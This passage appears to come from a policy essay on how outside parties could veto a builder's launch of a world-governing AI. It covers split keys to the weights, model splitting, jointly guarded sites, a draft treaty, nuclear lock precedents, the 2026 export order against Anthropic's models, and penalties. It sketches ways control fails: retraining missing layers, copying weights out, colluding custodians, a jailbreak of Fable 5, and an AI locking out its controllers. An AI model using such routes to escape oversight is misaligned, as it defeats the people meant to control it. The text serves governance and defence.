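A builder that has defeated the locks on its chips still needs the chips themselves and the weights to load onto them. If someone else holds either one, the builder has to persuade, trick or rob that custodian before it can launch. Much of this is ordinary practice. Companies rent computers, and cryptocurrency owners split their keys among several people. Keeping a model from its own maker is more unusual, because the maker has had the weights since training began.

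### Splitting the key to the weights

The simplest way to give others control of a weights file is to encrypt it and divide the key among them. Every encrypted copy of the hypothetical builder's 2-terabyte file is then unreadable without the key, which may be only 256 bits long. Shamir's secret sharing, a method from 1979, divides the key so that people holding fewer shares than are needed to rebuild it learn nothing about it. If the key were simply cut into three parts, two holders together would have only the remaining third to guess.

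Suppose that the key is the number 7 and that three holders must agree to use it. Whoever splits the key, called the dealer, picks two more numbers at random, here 3 and 5, and writes

$$f(x) = 7+3x+5x^2 \pmod{31},$$

where "mod 31" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 31. Each holder receives the value of the polynomial at one position:

$$f(1)=15, \qquad f(2)=33\equiv 2, \qquad f(3)=61\equiv 30.$$

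Three points are enough to fix a curve of this kind, so the three holders together can work back to its value at zero, which is the key. For these positions the formula is

$$f(0)=3f(1)-3f(2)+f(3)=3\times15-3\times2+30=69\equiv 7 \pmod{31}.$$

Two holders can't recover the key. If the first two pool their shares, 15 and 2, they can work out that the key equals the third share plus 8. But the third share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 30, so the key is too. The dealer can also issue more shares from the same curve. The fourth would be 6 and the fifth 23, and any three of the five holders could then recover the key.

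This secrecy doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard, so even an AI that was very good at breaking ciphers would gain nothing from two shares. It might attack the encryption on the file instead. Holders who worried about that could split the weights themselves, not just the key. Each share would then be as large as the original, so five holders would need five 2-terabyte disks, which cost very little compared with training the model.

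A holder can cheat by handing in a false share. If the third holder gives 29 instead of 30, the sum comes to 6 and the file stays locked. If the other two have already read out their shares, the cheat has all three real shares and is the only person who knows the key. Holders should therefore enter their shares into a sealed device that doesn't display them. The dealer can also cheat, by handing out shares that don't belong to the same curve. Verifiable secret sharing, a later refinement, lets the holders check for this.

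No such check can show that the dealer no longer has the key, or that nobody copied the weights before encrypting them. Here the dealer would probably be the builder, which could still use the weights on its own if it had kept the key or an unencrypted copy.

Splitting the key also leaves the weights exposed whenever the model runs. Ordinary chips can compute only with decrypted weights, so once the key holders unlock them for a safety test or a day of customer service, a readable copy sits in the memory of somebody's machines.

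### Running a model that nobody can read

Cryptographers have two ways to compute with numbers while keeping them hidden. With homomorphic encryption, a machine works on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and the key holders decide whether to decrypt the result. With secure multi-party computation, each party holds a fragment of every number that reveals nothing on its own, computes on its fragments, and combines its results with the others' at the end. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists both as possible ways for several parties to govern one model. Secure multi-party computation would be close to an ideal veto if every party had to take part in every step, since any of them could then stop the AI at any step by withdrawing.

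Both are far too slow. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for rented models, the first system to run a 7-billion-parameter model this way took about five minutes for each token (a word or piece of a word). It also relied on the three parties to follow the procedure, even if they tried to peek. In 72 hours it would produce 864 tokens, or about two pages. At two bytes per parameter, the invented model would have about a trillion parameters, more than 140 times as many. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts the practical limit of existing frameworks at models with tens of millions of parameters. No company could serve customers at such speeds, and reviewers couldn't test a model properly.

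Splitting the model itself between two parties takes less computing. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes one party holding the first layer of a neural network and another holding the rest. The first party runs its layer and sends the results to the second, which finishes the calculation. This adds little computing, and neither party can run the whole model alone. But either party can train a replacement for the part it lacks.

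Martic and colleagues measured how hard it is to recover missing parameters by wiping one layer of a trained network and retraining until its performance recovered. They assumed an attacker with the training data and everything else except the missing parameters, which describes a builder fairly well. The number of missing parameters mattered less than their type and position. Networks with shortcuts between layers were easier to repair, which is discouraging because the language models of 2026 also use such shortcuts. However, the study tested image classifiers and game-playing agents, not language models, and its results show only how quickly known methods work, so a cleverer attacker might do better.

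Even an imperfect split could be useful against a small hidden cluster. Suppose that replacing the missing part takes a tenth of the original training, and that the original took $10^{26}$ operations. The builder's 100,000 chips could do the work in a little over a day at their theoretical top speed, while sixteen chips would need 20 years. The builder would therefore need a large data centre before it could launch on sixteen chips, and outsiders can watch large data centres. Splitting the model would again be useless if the builder had kept a complete copy.

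For now, a frontier model has to be readable somewhere in order to run, and the custodians' job is to control where. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitor it closely. Limiting outgoing data would help, since at 1 megabit a second the invented model's weights would take about 185 days to leave. That would stop a thief, but text would still get through. The limit would therefore do little against an AI acting from inside the building, so someone has to control the building as well.

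### Cloud companies and jointly guarded sites

Cloud companies already serve as custodians and can switch off the builder's machines without any new technology, but they have no obligation to the reviewers. A contract could require a cloud company to cut the power when it receives the reviewers' signed refusal, and protect the company from damages if the refusal turns out to be mistaken.

Every supplier would still have to obey. If the invented builder's four sites belong to four companies, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of cutting the power in time, the chance that all four do so is

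$$0.9^4 \approx 66\%.$$

A cloud company would also be in a poor position to refuse if a government asked it to copy the builder's weights.

At a jointly guarded site, parties that distrust one another would each post their own guards and fit their own locks and power switches, so any one party could stop the machines. If each of two guard forces had an independent 90 per cent chance of acting in time, the chance that at least one did so would be 99 per cent. With four such sites, the chance of stopping the machines at all of them would be about 96 per cent. Custody therefore works best with few sites and several guard forces at each, whereas companies spread their computing among suppliers.

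No such site exists for a frontier model. Baker and colleagues say that small clusters that rival parties can physically secure together still have to be built. Scher and Thiergart also want data centres that every side trusts not to leak secrets. Both proposals are for checking reports, for example by re-running part of a computation that a country has declared. A site that held the only readable copy of a world-governing AI would have to be larger and would attract thieves and saboteurs from around the world.

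### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed plan for putting computers under outside control is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid anyone to develop or deploy an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The ban would almost certainly cover a world-governing AI.

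The draft applies to any cluster with more computing power or more memory than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would have to keep such clusters in declared, monitored facilities. The draft would cover the sixteen GH200s in the invented launch because they exceed the memory limit, with about 2,300 gigabytes against 1,280, though they only equal the limit on computing power. The builder might avoid the requirement by storing each weight in half as many bits, which would shrink the file to 1 terabyte, usually with little loss of quality. It could then use sixteen ordinary H100s.

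Governments would have 120 days to find every covered cluster of existing chips and bring it into a declared facility, but they would not have to confiscate anything. A large data centre could stay where it was and in private hands, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely. Governments would update their registers every 90 days, and nobody could move chips without two weeks' notice and the approval of the coalition's technical body. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

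Scher and colleagues think that finding clusters of 10,000 chips or more would be fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They still chose a limit of sixteen chips, partly because lower limits would be even harder to enforce.

Monitoring inside the declared facilities would be continuous, and could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power meters and re-runs of declared work. If the inspectors could not be sure enough of what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Shutting down in case of doubt is the right default for a veto. Keeping officials permanently on site has precedents. Two federal inspectors work at every American commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate unless a federal inspector is there.

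The rules for undeclared sites are much too slow for a launch. A government that suspected a hidden cluster could request a challenge inspection, and the country concerned would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the coalition's decision. Officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. But 24 hours is a third of the time the hypothetical launch takes, and that period begins only after the coalition decides. A country that asked another for an explanation might wait 36 hours for an acknowledgement and five days for an answer.

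The decision also needs a consensus of the coalition's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. They may not sign without this power, but it means that a government could use its vote to prevent the inspection of a builder it supports.

The draft agreement controls the training of new models more tightly than the use of existing ones. It bans training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, and smaller runs above $10^{22}$ need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present. Scher and colleagues concentrate on training because verifying that nobody is creating a new AI is much easier than verifying that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous. They write that governments would need more invasive controls if someone had already trained a model that was dangerous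 to run, which is the situation a launch veto addresses. They also accept that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

### A single government project

A single government might also have custody, if it took over building advanced AI. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how the United States could run such a project safely, without arguing that it should. She proposes that Congress give a civilian board of technical experts the legal power to forbid particular steps. Before training a model, using it internally, or giving it further access to systems or data, the technical teams would have to present evidence that the step was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree.

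The vote before internal use comes closer to a launch veto than anything in the draft treaty, because it applies to a finished but unreleased model. The American boards that Hastings-Woodhouse uses as a template have five members. If a supermajority meant two thirds, four of the five would have to approve, so any two could block internal use.

Any member of the project's technical staff could also have a training run halted at once, through a single contact who would stay away from the model so that it couldn't manipulate them. Longer halts would need increasingly senior approval. The President could order a halt alone, but would have to go through the same contact, because the data centres would be air-gapped (cut off from outside networks) for security and so couldn't have a remote off-switch.

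The air gap is a better launch barrier than its role in the proposal suggests. An AI in a sealed building can do little outside it until somebody connects a cable, carries out a disk or acts on its advice. Guards can watch for cables and disks, and a board could hold the only key to the room where the cable would be connected.

As proposed, though, the board would have no physical control over the launch. It would have a law behind it, a vote, and the same access to the buildings as the contractors. The government that wanted the launch would employ the guards, own the chips and possess the weights. A President who ignored the board would be breaking the law but could still launch the AI. The project would protect the public much better from a reckless engineer than from a reckless government. The board or some outside party could bind the government only if it had custody of something the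 launch required.

### Locks and keys on nuclear weapons

Governments have long experience of preventing the people who possess a weapon from using it. Between 1958 and 1963, the Royal Air Force operated sixty American Thor missiles from bases in England. Britain owned the missiles and the United States owned the warheads. Launching one required both a British officer's key, which started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key, which armed the warhead. Either government could therefore block a launch by withholding its key, even if the other ignored its objection.

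Nobody is known to have tried to launch a Thor without the American key, so nobody knows whether the arrangement would have stopped a British crew prepared to take the key by force. American control was weak elsewhere in Europe. In late 1960, members of Congress touring NATO bases found West German aircraft standing ready with American nuclear bombs on board. The only guard was a young American sentry with a rifle, who could hardly have stopped the pilots from taking off.

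That visit helped bring about code locks, known as permissive action links, which President Kennedy ordered for American weapons in Europe in 1962. A locked weapon will not arm without the right code, and later models disable themselves after too many wrong guesses. A thief or an ally who seized a bomb would have to take it apart and rebuild it to use it. In July 2016, after a failed coup, the Turkish authorities arrested the Turkish commander of Incirlik air base and cut off its outside power for about a week. The United States was thought to store about fifty bombs there. Nobody tried to take them, but because of the locks, seizing the base would not have been enough to gain control of the bombs.

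A lock works only if people use it properly. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, because commanders feared delay more than an unauthorised launch. The Air Force later denied this. Until the 1990s, American missile submarines could launch without a code from outside, so preventing an unauthorised launch depended on the crew.

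The **two-person rule** forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls. In a Minuteman control centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum reported in 1978 that officers had worked out how one of them could turn both keys with a spoon and a piece of string, once the other was out of the way. The crew of a second control centre normally had to agree to the launch as well, which made the trick much less useful.

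People also stop checking. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, thinking they carried dummy warheads. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and it took about 36 hours for anyone to notice that the warheads were missing from storage. Several people were responsible for checking, and each relied on someone else to have done it. The rule also applies only to the people who carry out an order. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

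No country is known to have suffered an unauthorised nuclear launch, but few people are known to have attempted one. The record supports relying on physical locks over promises, and it suggests that institutions under pressure to act quickly will weaken their own locks. A builder racing a rival would face similar pressure.

Unlike a warhead, a weights file can be stolen by copying it, which leaves the original in place. A missing warhead can be noticed, although that took 36 hours at Minot. A warhead's code lock also stays with it if it is stolen, whereas decrypted weights have no lock. Crews almost never need to arm a warhead, so the codes can stay in a safe, but a commercial model runs all day for millions of customers, which is a reason for thousands of employees and machines to handle the decrypted weights.

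The Thor case also differs from AI because the United States made the warheads and kept its own key when it lent them out. With AI, the maker is the party that has to be restrained, and outsiders would be asking it to hand over something it already had.

### Who restrains the custodians

A custodian with readable weights and sixteen chips can launch as easily as the builder can. The custodian might be a government that wants the AI for itself, or one technician with access to both. Baker and colleagues warn that systems for verifying AI agreements could concentrate power. If a system can be used for enforcement as well as checking, they advise requiring several parties to approve any action.

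The first safeguard is to separate the weights from the chips. One custodian could store the encrypted weights, others could hold the key, and another could own the data centre, so that none of them could launch alone. The data centre is the weak point because its owner controls the machines where the weights become readable. The key holders would need either sealed processors that decrypt the weights internally or their own guards beside the servers.

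**Rival custodians** watch one another more carefully than friends do. An American guard and a Chinese guard would each have strong reason to report the other for copying a disk. This is why the draft treaty gives both governments all of the coalition's information and lets each run its own checks. But rivals also spy, and a competitor with a veto may raise safety objections just to delay other companies' products. Two rivals could even agree to launch together and divide the gains, at the expense of everyone who had no guard there.

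Higher thresholds make collusion harder but obstruction easier. The table is for five key holders, each assumed to have an independent 5 per cent chance of being willing to help a forbidden launch and the same chance of withholding a share for money or political favours.

| Shares needed | Holders who must collude | Chance of enough colluders | Holders who can block | Chance of enough extortionists |
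|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 2.3% | 4 | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.12% | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 0.003% | 2 | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0.00003% | 1 | 22.6% |

Requiring every holder to agree appears to protect well against a bad launch, but it also gives each holder a means of extortion. If the holders control the builder's everyday access to its own model, any one of them could threaten to shut down a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The builder would soon seek a lower threshold or a secret copy.

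As with chip licences, the rule should be lenient for everyday use and strict for a launch, and the reviewers should have a veto that the other holders can't override. The review board could get this veto by holding a separate key to the cable room, or to whatever else only a launch requires, with the key split among its members so that no single member can sell it. Halts can follow the Hastings-Woodhouse proposal, in which one worried person can stop the machines briefly but needs senior approval to keep them stopped. An extortionist would then have little leverage, because one person could cause only an hour's delay.

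The figures in the table are too optimistic if the holders resemble one another. Five executives in one country could all receive the same court order at once, and a builder with enough money can bribe three people as easily as one. Holders should live under different governments and have different employers. They also need backups of their shares, as the holders of signing keys do.

### Custody before the model exists

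Nobody can prove that every copy of a file has been deleted. Once a builder has had a finished, readable model on its own machines, even briefly, anyone who takes custody later has to trust the builder's word that it kept no copy. Other parties therefore have to take custody of the weights and computers before the model is finished, and in practice well before.

During training, a developer regularly saves the current weights, called a checkpoint, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. A 30-day run that saved every hour would leave 720 of them. The last few would be almost as capable as the finished model, and a builder that had one could complete the training later with a fraction of the computing. The custodians therefore have to control the first checkpoint and all those after it. The work has to happen roughly in this order:

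1. The parties choose the custodians, the thresholds and the grounds for refusal, while nobody yet knows which builder will finish first.
2. They find the large clusters and bring them under guard. The draft treaty allows 120 days for this, and it would take longer if the guarded sites still had to be built.
3. They restrict the data that can leave the training site, and remove or seal any equipment that could store a copy.
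4. A sealed device at the site generates the encryption key, splits it, and lets the holders check their shares. The builder never sees the whole key. The holders practise recovering a worthless file first.
5. Training begins, and the site encrypts every checkpoint before storing it.
6. The reviewers test the finished model inside the site. A launch needs their key, so if they do nothing the model stays where it is.

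A builder that trains in secret escapes all six steps. Custody also can't recall the models that companies had already trained by December 2026, though it could keep later models from leaving. The builder could start a secret run from an old model, but it would still need a large amount of computing to catch up, which is the part outsiders can most easily see.

The most practical reason for a builder to accept outside custody is that it needs chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that governments let companies gather large numbers of advanced chips only if they submit to oversight, and let countries import such chips only if they have an approved system of regulation. A company that refused custody would then lose its supply. Belfield also describes a joint project between the United States, its allies and private companies, which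 would train the largest models at heavily secured sites and split the very large cost among the participants.

This incentive depends on progress continuing to require huge amounts of computing. Belfield acknowledges that large improvements in algorithms or distributed training would weaken it. A company waiting for next year's chips also has much more to lose than one with its own chip designs and data centres, though even the latter depends on a few factories to make its chips.

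Custody also protects the builder. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 met the third of RAND's five security levels, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Guards, sealed rooms and split keys would make the weights harder for anyone to steal. A company that couldn't defend its weights against a foreign state might welcome a government that could. Rivals would also have less reason to attack a site if their own guards were inside it.

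A builder that is unsure of winning has a further reason to accept custody. If five builders each think they have a one-in-five chance of finishing first, each sees an 80 per cent chance of living under someone else's AI. A rule that binds whoever finishes first is therefore more likely to protect each builder than to restrain it. This reason applies only if the custodians hold every serious competitor's weights, and only while the race is open. A leader that thinks its chance of finishing first is 95 per cent gains little from the bargain, and one that has already finished gains nothing. Governments would have to make the offer while the leading builders were still unsure of winning and still waiting for chips.

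## Licences, court orders and government bans

A government can order a builder to stop even if it holds none of the builder's weights or chips. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, and within hours the company switched both off for everyone. A builder determined to launch might ignore such an order, and few AI laws cover that case.

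### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computers, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an official cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

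At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everybody.

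Lutnick relied on export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. He cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It can do this in a private "is-informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and needs no public rule-making.

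The legal basis was doubtful. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that using software over the internet is not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department the power over remote access that Lutnick assumed in his letter it already had. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer and never sees the weights or the source code. The department's own rules don't count potential access to a technology as a release of it, which weakens a reply the department might make, that a rival can train a copy from enough answers. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

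Within Anthropic, the order covered foreign employees, including those working in the United States, but American citizens and permanent residents could go on running both models. That would be an enormous gap in a launch veto, because a team of Americans could start a world-governing AI in a data centre in Memphis without exporting anything, at least until the AI copied itself abroad. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export law applies most clearly to the weights themselves, but that controlling them would mainly shut out a company's foreign researchers, including some who might be needed to fix the problem.

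Negotiations took two and a half weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI that screens requests) that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had also promised the government more access to future models before release.

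The shutdown may have been a mistake. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's own testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has a stake in the matter, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the flaw made a cyber weapon operable. But for a launch veto, the order's timing is a bigger worry than a possible false alarm. American officials had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release, yet the order came three days after the release.

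### Voluntary review and approved customers

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order that made government review of new models voluntary. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) lets developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their ability to attack and defend computers. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

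OpenAI soon found that voluntary review could be fairly strict. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had to approve each customer, which OpenAI had not expected. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* describes the customers more mildly as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government" and adds that such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration allowed a broad launch on 8 July.

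A White House official said in July that the government does not approve AI releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites both this position and a CNBC report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both accounts could be true in a narrow sense, since approving a list of customers is not formally the same as approving a release, but the difference would matter little to a company allowed to serve only the customers on the list.

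The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but had not published it by 10 September, when CBS News reported on it. The companies invited to the White House agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), while much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials had encouraged the companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. That timing suits tests of the safeguards customers will encounter, but it is much too late for a launch veto, because a builder could have been running the model internally for months by then. The tests also measure whether a model can break into computers, whereas reviewers of a world-governing AI would mainly need to know what it was trying to achieve.

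### Why the companies complied

According to the government, Anthropic refused a request and then obeyed an order on the same subject. The threat of prosecution is an obvious reason. The company had also filed confidentially for a stock-market listing a few weeks earlier, at a valuation above $900 billion, and few investors would have bought shares in a company openly breaking national-security law.

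In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding but said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

OpenAI cooperated because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release. It had also just seen what happened to Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that administers export controls, told a House hearing in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary path (S&P Global, 2026). The government is also a large customer, and Tillipman (2026) argued that it could use its purchasing to impose the licensing requirement that the executive order disclaims.

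These pressures work on a company that wants to stay in business. A builder about to launch a world-governing AI might not care about its share price, federal contracts or customers. Nobody tested the government's ability to use force either, because Anthropic switched off its own models and officials did not have to enter a data centre and disconnect them.

The episode is still a mildly encouraging sign about the people around a builder. Managers who defied a public order would have to justify themselves to engineers, directors and cloud suppliers, most of whom would not want to commit a crime.

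### What existing laws and bills cover

To enforce a launch veto, a law needs to cover the builder's internal use of its AI, name someone who can decide, let that person act within hours, and include a way to deal with a builder that disobeys. The table shows which of these requirements each of the main powers already enacted meets.

| Law | Power over an internal launch | Who decides | Speed | Penalty for disobedience |
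|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Can bar foreign nationals, including staff | Commerce Department | Immediate, once signed | Up to 20 years in prison, and fines |
| California's SB 53 | None, but large developers must report their assessments of risk from internal use | Nobody can forbid a launch | Incident reports within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None | Nobody can forbid a launch | Incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
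| EU AI Act | Uncertain, because it mainly covers models on the European market | European Commission | Probably weeks or longer | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two state laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, which could help reviewers learn that a dangerous model exists. But the usual reporting deadlines are too long to stop a launch. The hypothetical builder needs 72 hours to launch, and the RAISE Act gives it 72 hours to report an incident. California's SB 53 usually allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

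If an evaluation gives the European Commission serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce the risk, and it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It has been able to fine these providers since August 2026. However, withdrawing a model only keeps it from European customers, and the builder still has the file. The preamble to the AI Act also suggests that the rules don't apply to a model used purely for a company's internal processes, provided those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are unaffected. A world-governing AI would certainly affect people's rights, but a builder's lawyers could dispute this for longer than three days.

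Congress is considering stronger powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's **MONITOR Act** would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If the regulator did nothing, the model could not legally be released, which is the right default. But a builder can launch from its own data centres without releasing anything, so the act would cover that launch only if its definition of release included internal use.

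Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Officials could still block models under it, but they would have less basis for explaining to a judge why they blocked one and allowed another.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This is probably the most useful idea in the three proposals, because an evaluator in the building might notice an internal launch in its first hours. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028.

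The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Someone would have to sue after the harm, in a court that still had power over the builder.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced a fourth bill, the **AI Kill Switch Act**. According to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Lieu's office, it would require frontier companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down an advanced model in an emergency. This would help a builder that wanted to regain control of its AI, but would do little to stop one that wanted the AI to continue, because the company itself would operate the switch.

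The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* describes a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked its controllers out. That scenario is a good reason to have a switch that people operate by hand and that works without a password.

Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The hypothetical launch could finish in half that time.

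### Fines against a trillion-dollar company

A penalty deters a builder only if its size, multiplied by the chance of being caught and made to pay, exceeds what the builder expects to gain. If $F$ is the penalty, $c$ the chance of paying it and $G$ the gain, the condition is

$$cF > G.$$

The maximum fine for a first violation of the RAISE Act is $1 million. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The fine would therefore be

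$$\frac{\$1\ \text{million}}{\$1.75\ \text{trillion}} \approx 0.00006\%$$

of the company's value. The same share of $100,000 is about six cents.

Suppose a forbidden launch would raise the value of such a company by 1 per cent, or $17.5 billion, and the builder thinks it has an even chance of having to pay a fine. The fine would have to exceed $35 billion to deter the builder, which is 35,000 times the maximum. Legislators meant the RAISE fine to make companies publish documents and report incidents, and it may be adequate for that.

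The European fine is much larger. A company with a turnover of $100 billion could owe $3 billion, but that is still only 0.17 per cent of $1.75 trillion.

Higher fines would help up to a point, but no court can collect more than the company has. If a builder that cares only about money faced an even chance of losing all $1.75 trillion, its expected loss would be $875 billion. Control of the world economy, which produces well over $100 trillion a year, would be worth far more.

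Penalties are a much weaker deterrent if the AI can disable the enforcer, because only a builder whose launch failed could then be punished. To deter a builder 90 per cent confident of success, the penalty for failure must exceed nine times the prize, even if punishment is certain. If the courts would punish only half of all failed launches, it must exceed 18 times the prize. Legislators can raise the penalty, but a new statute won't make the builder less confident in its AI, and no penalty can deter a builder that is certain of success.

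They can do better by punishing preparation. Suppose the builder is certain that a launch would succeed, but police have a chance $q$ of catching it beforehand. It then holds back if

$$qF > (1-q)G.$$

With $q$ at 90 per cent, a penalty of just over one-ninth of the prize is enough to deter the builder. If the threat of arrest failed, the arrest itself would still prevent the launch. A useful statute would therefore make it a crime to copy a refused model out of its approved site, load it onto undeclared chips or switch off the logs that would reveal either act. Police could act on any of these offences before the AI had done anything.

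### Prison, seizure and orders to suppliers

Prison matters more than fines to an executive, because the company can't serve the sentence for her. The maximum sentence under American export law is 20 years. Someone who thinks she has a one in ten chance of serving all of it faces an expected two years in prison. A chief executive who expects to save or rule humanity might accept that, but an engineer who would get a bonus and a mention in the history books probably wouldn't.

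Criminal penalties therefore work best on the people who would gain least from the launch. If a launch needed five employees and each had an independent 30 per cent chance of refusing or reporting it out of fear of prison, the chance that at least one did so would be

$$1-0.7^5 \approx 83\%.$$

The builder can lower the chance that an insider reports the launch by choosing staff who believe in the project and by needing fewer of them. Legislators could raise that chance by offering rewards. The American securities regulator already pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases, and an engineer who reported a forbidden launch would deserve at least as much.

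**Seizing the data centres** takes the machines away from the builder even if legal penalties don't deter it. The best-known American seizure of private industry shows how quickly a government can formally take control. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the takeover was in force by the next day. The companies obeyed and sued. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no authority to seize the mills.

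The speed is encouraging, but Truman's government left the steel companies' presidents in charge of their own mills, as managers for the United States. A seizure like that would not stop a launch. Marshals would need to remove the builder's staff, cut off its remote access, and bring engineers who knew how to shut the machines down. They would have to do this at every site at about the same time, and they would miss any small cluster they didn't know about.

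**Orders to suppliers** are quicker. Under the federal rules of civil procedure, an injunction binds the builder, its employees and anyone who knows about the order and is actively helping the builder. A judge could therefore make a cloud company cut off the builder, and the order would give the company a good defence if the builder later sued for breach of contract.

A fine that a confident builder would ignore could easily persuade its cloud provider to cut off service. Suppose the provider earns $1 billion a month from the builder. Three more days of service would bring in about $100 million, while an even chance of a $10 billion fine is an expected loss of $5 billion, or 50 times as much. The provider also gets no share of the prize if the launch succeeds.

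Amazon's part in the June order suggests that suppliers may also provide the evidence. They examine their customers' models for their own reasons and have engineers who understand those models. But suppliers have no leverage over a builder that has its own sixteen chips and a generator.

### An emergency order against a 72-hour launch

Courts can act within hours. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order, normally for up to 14 days, without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. Judges can also approve search warrants by telephone. But both are available only if the launch would break a law, and as of December 2026 it is unclear which law that would be if the whole launch took place inside the United States.

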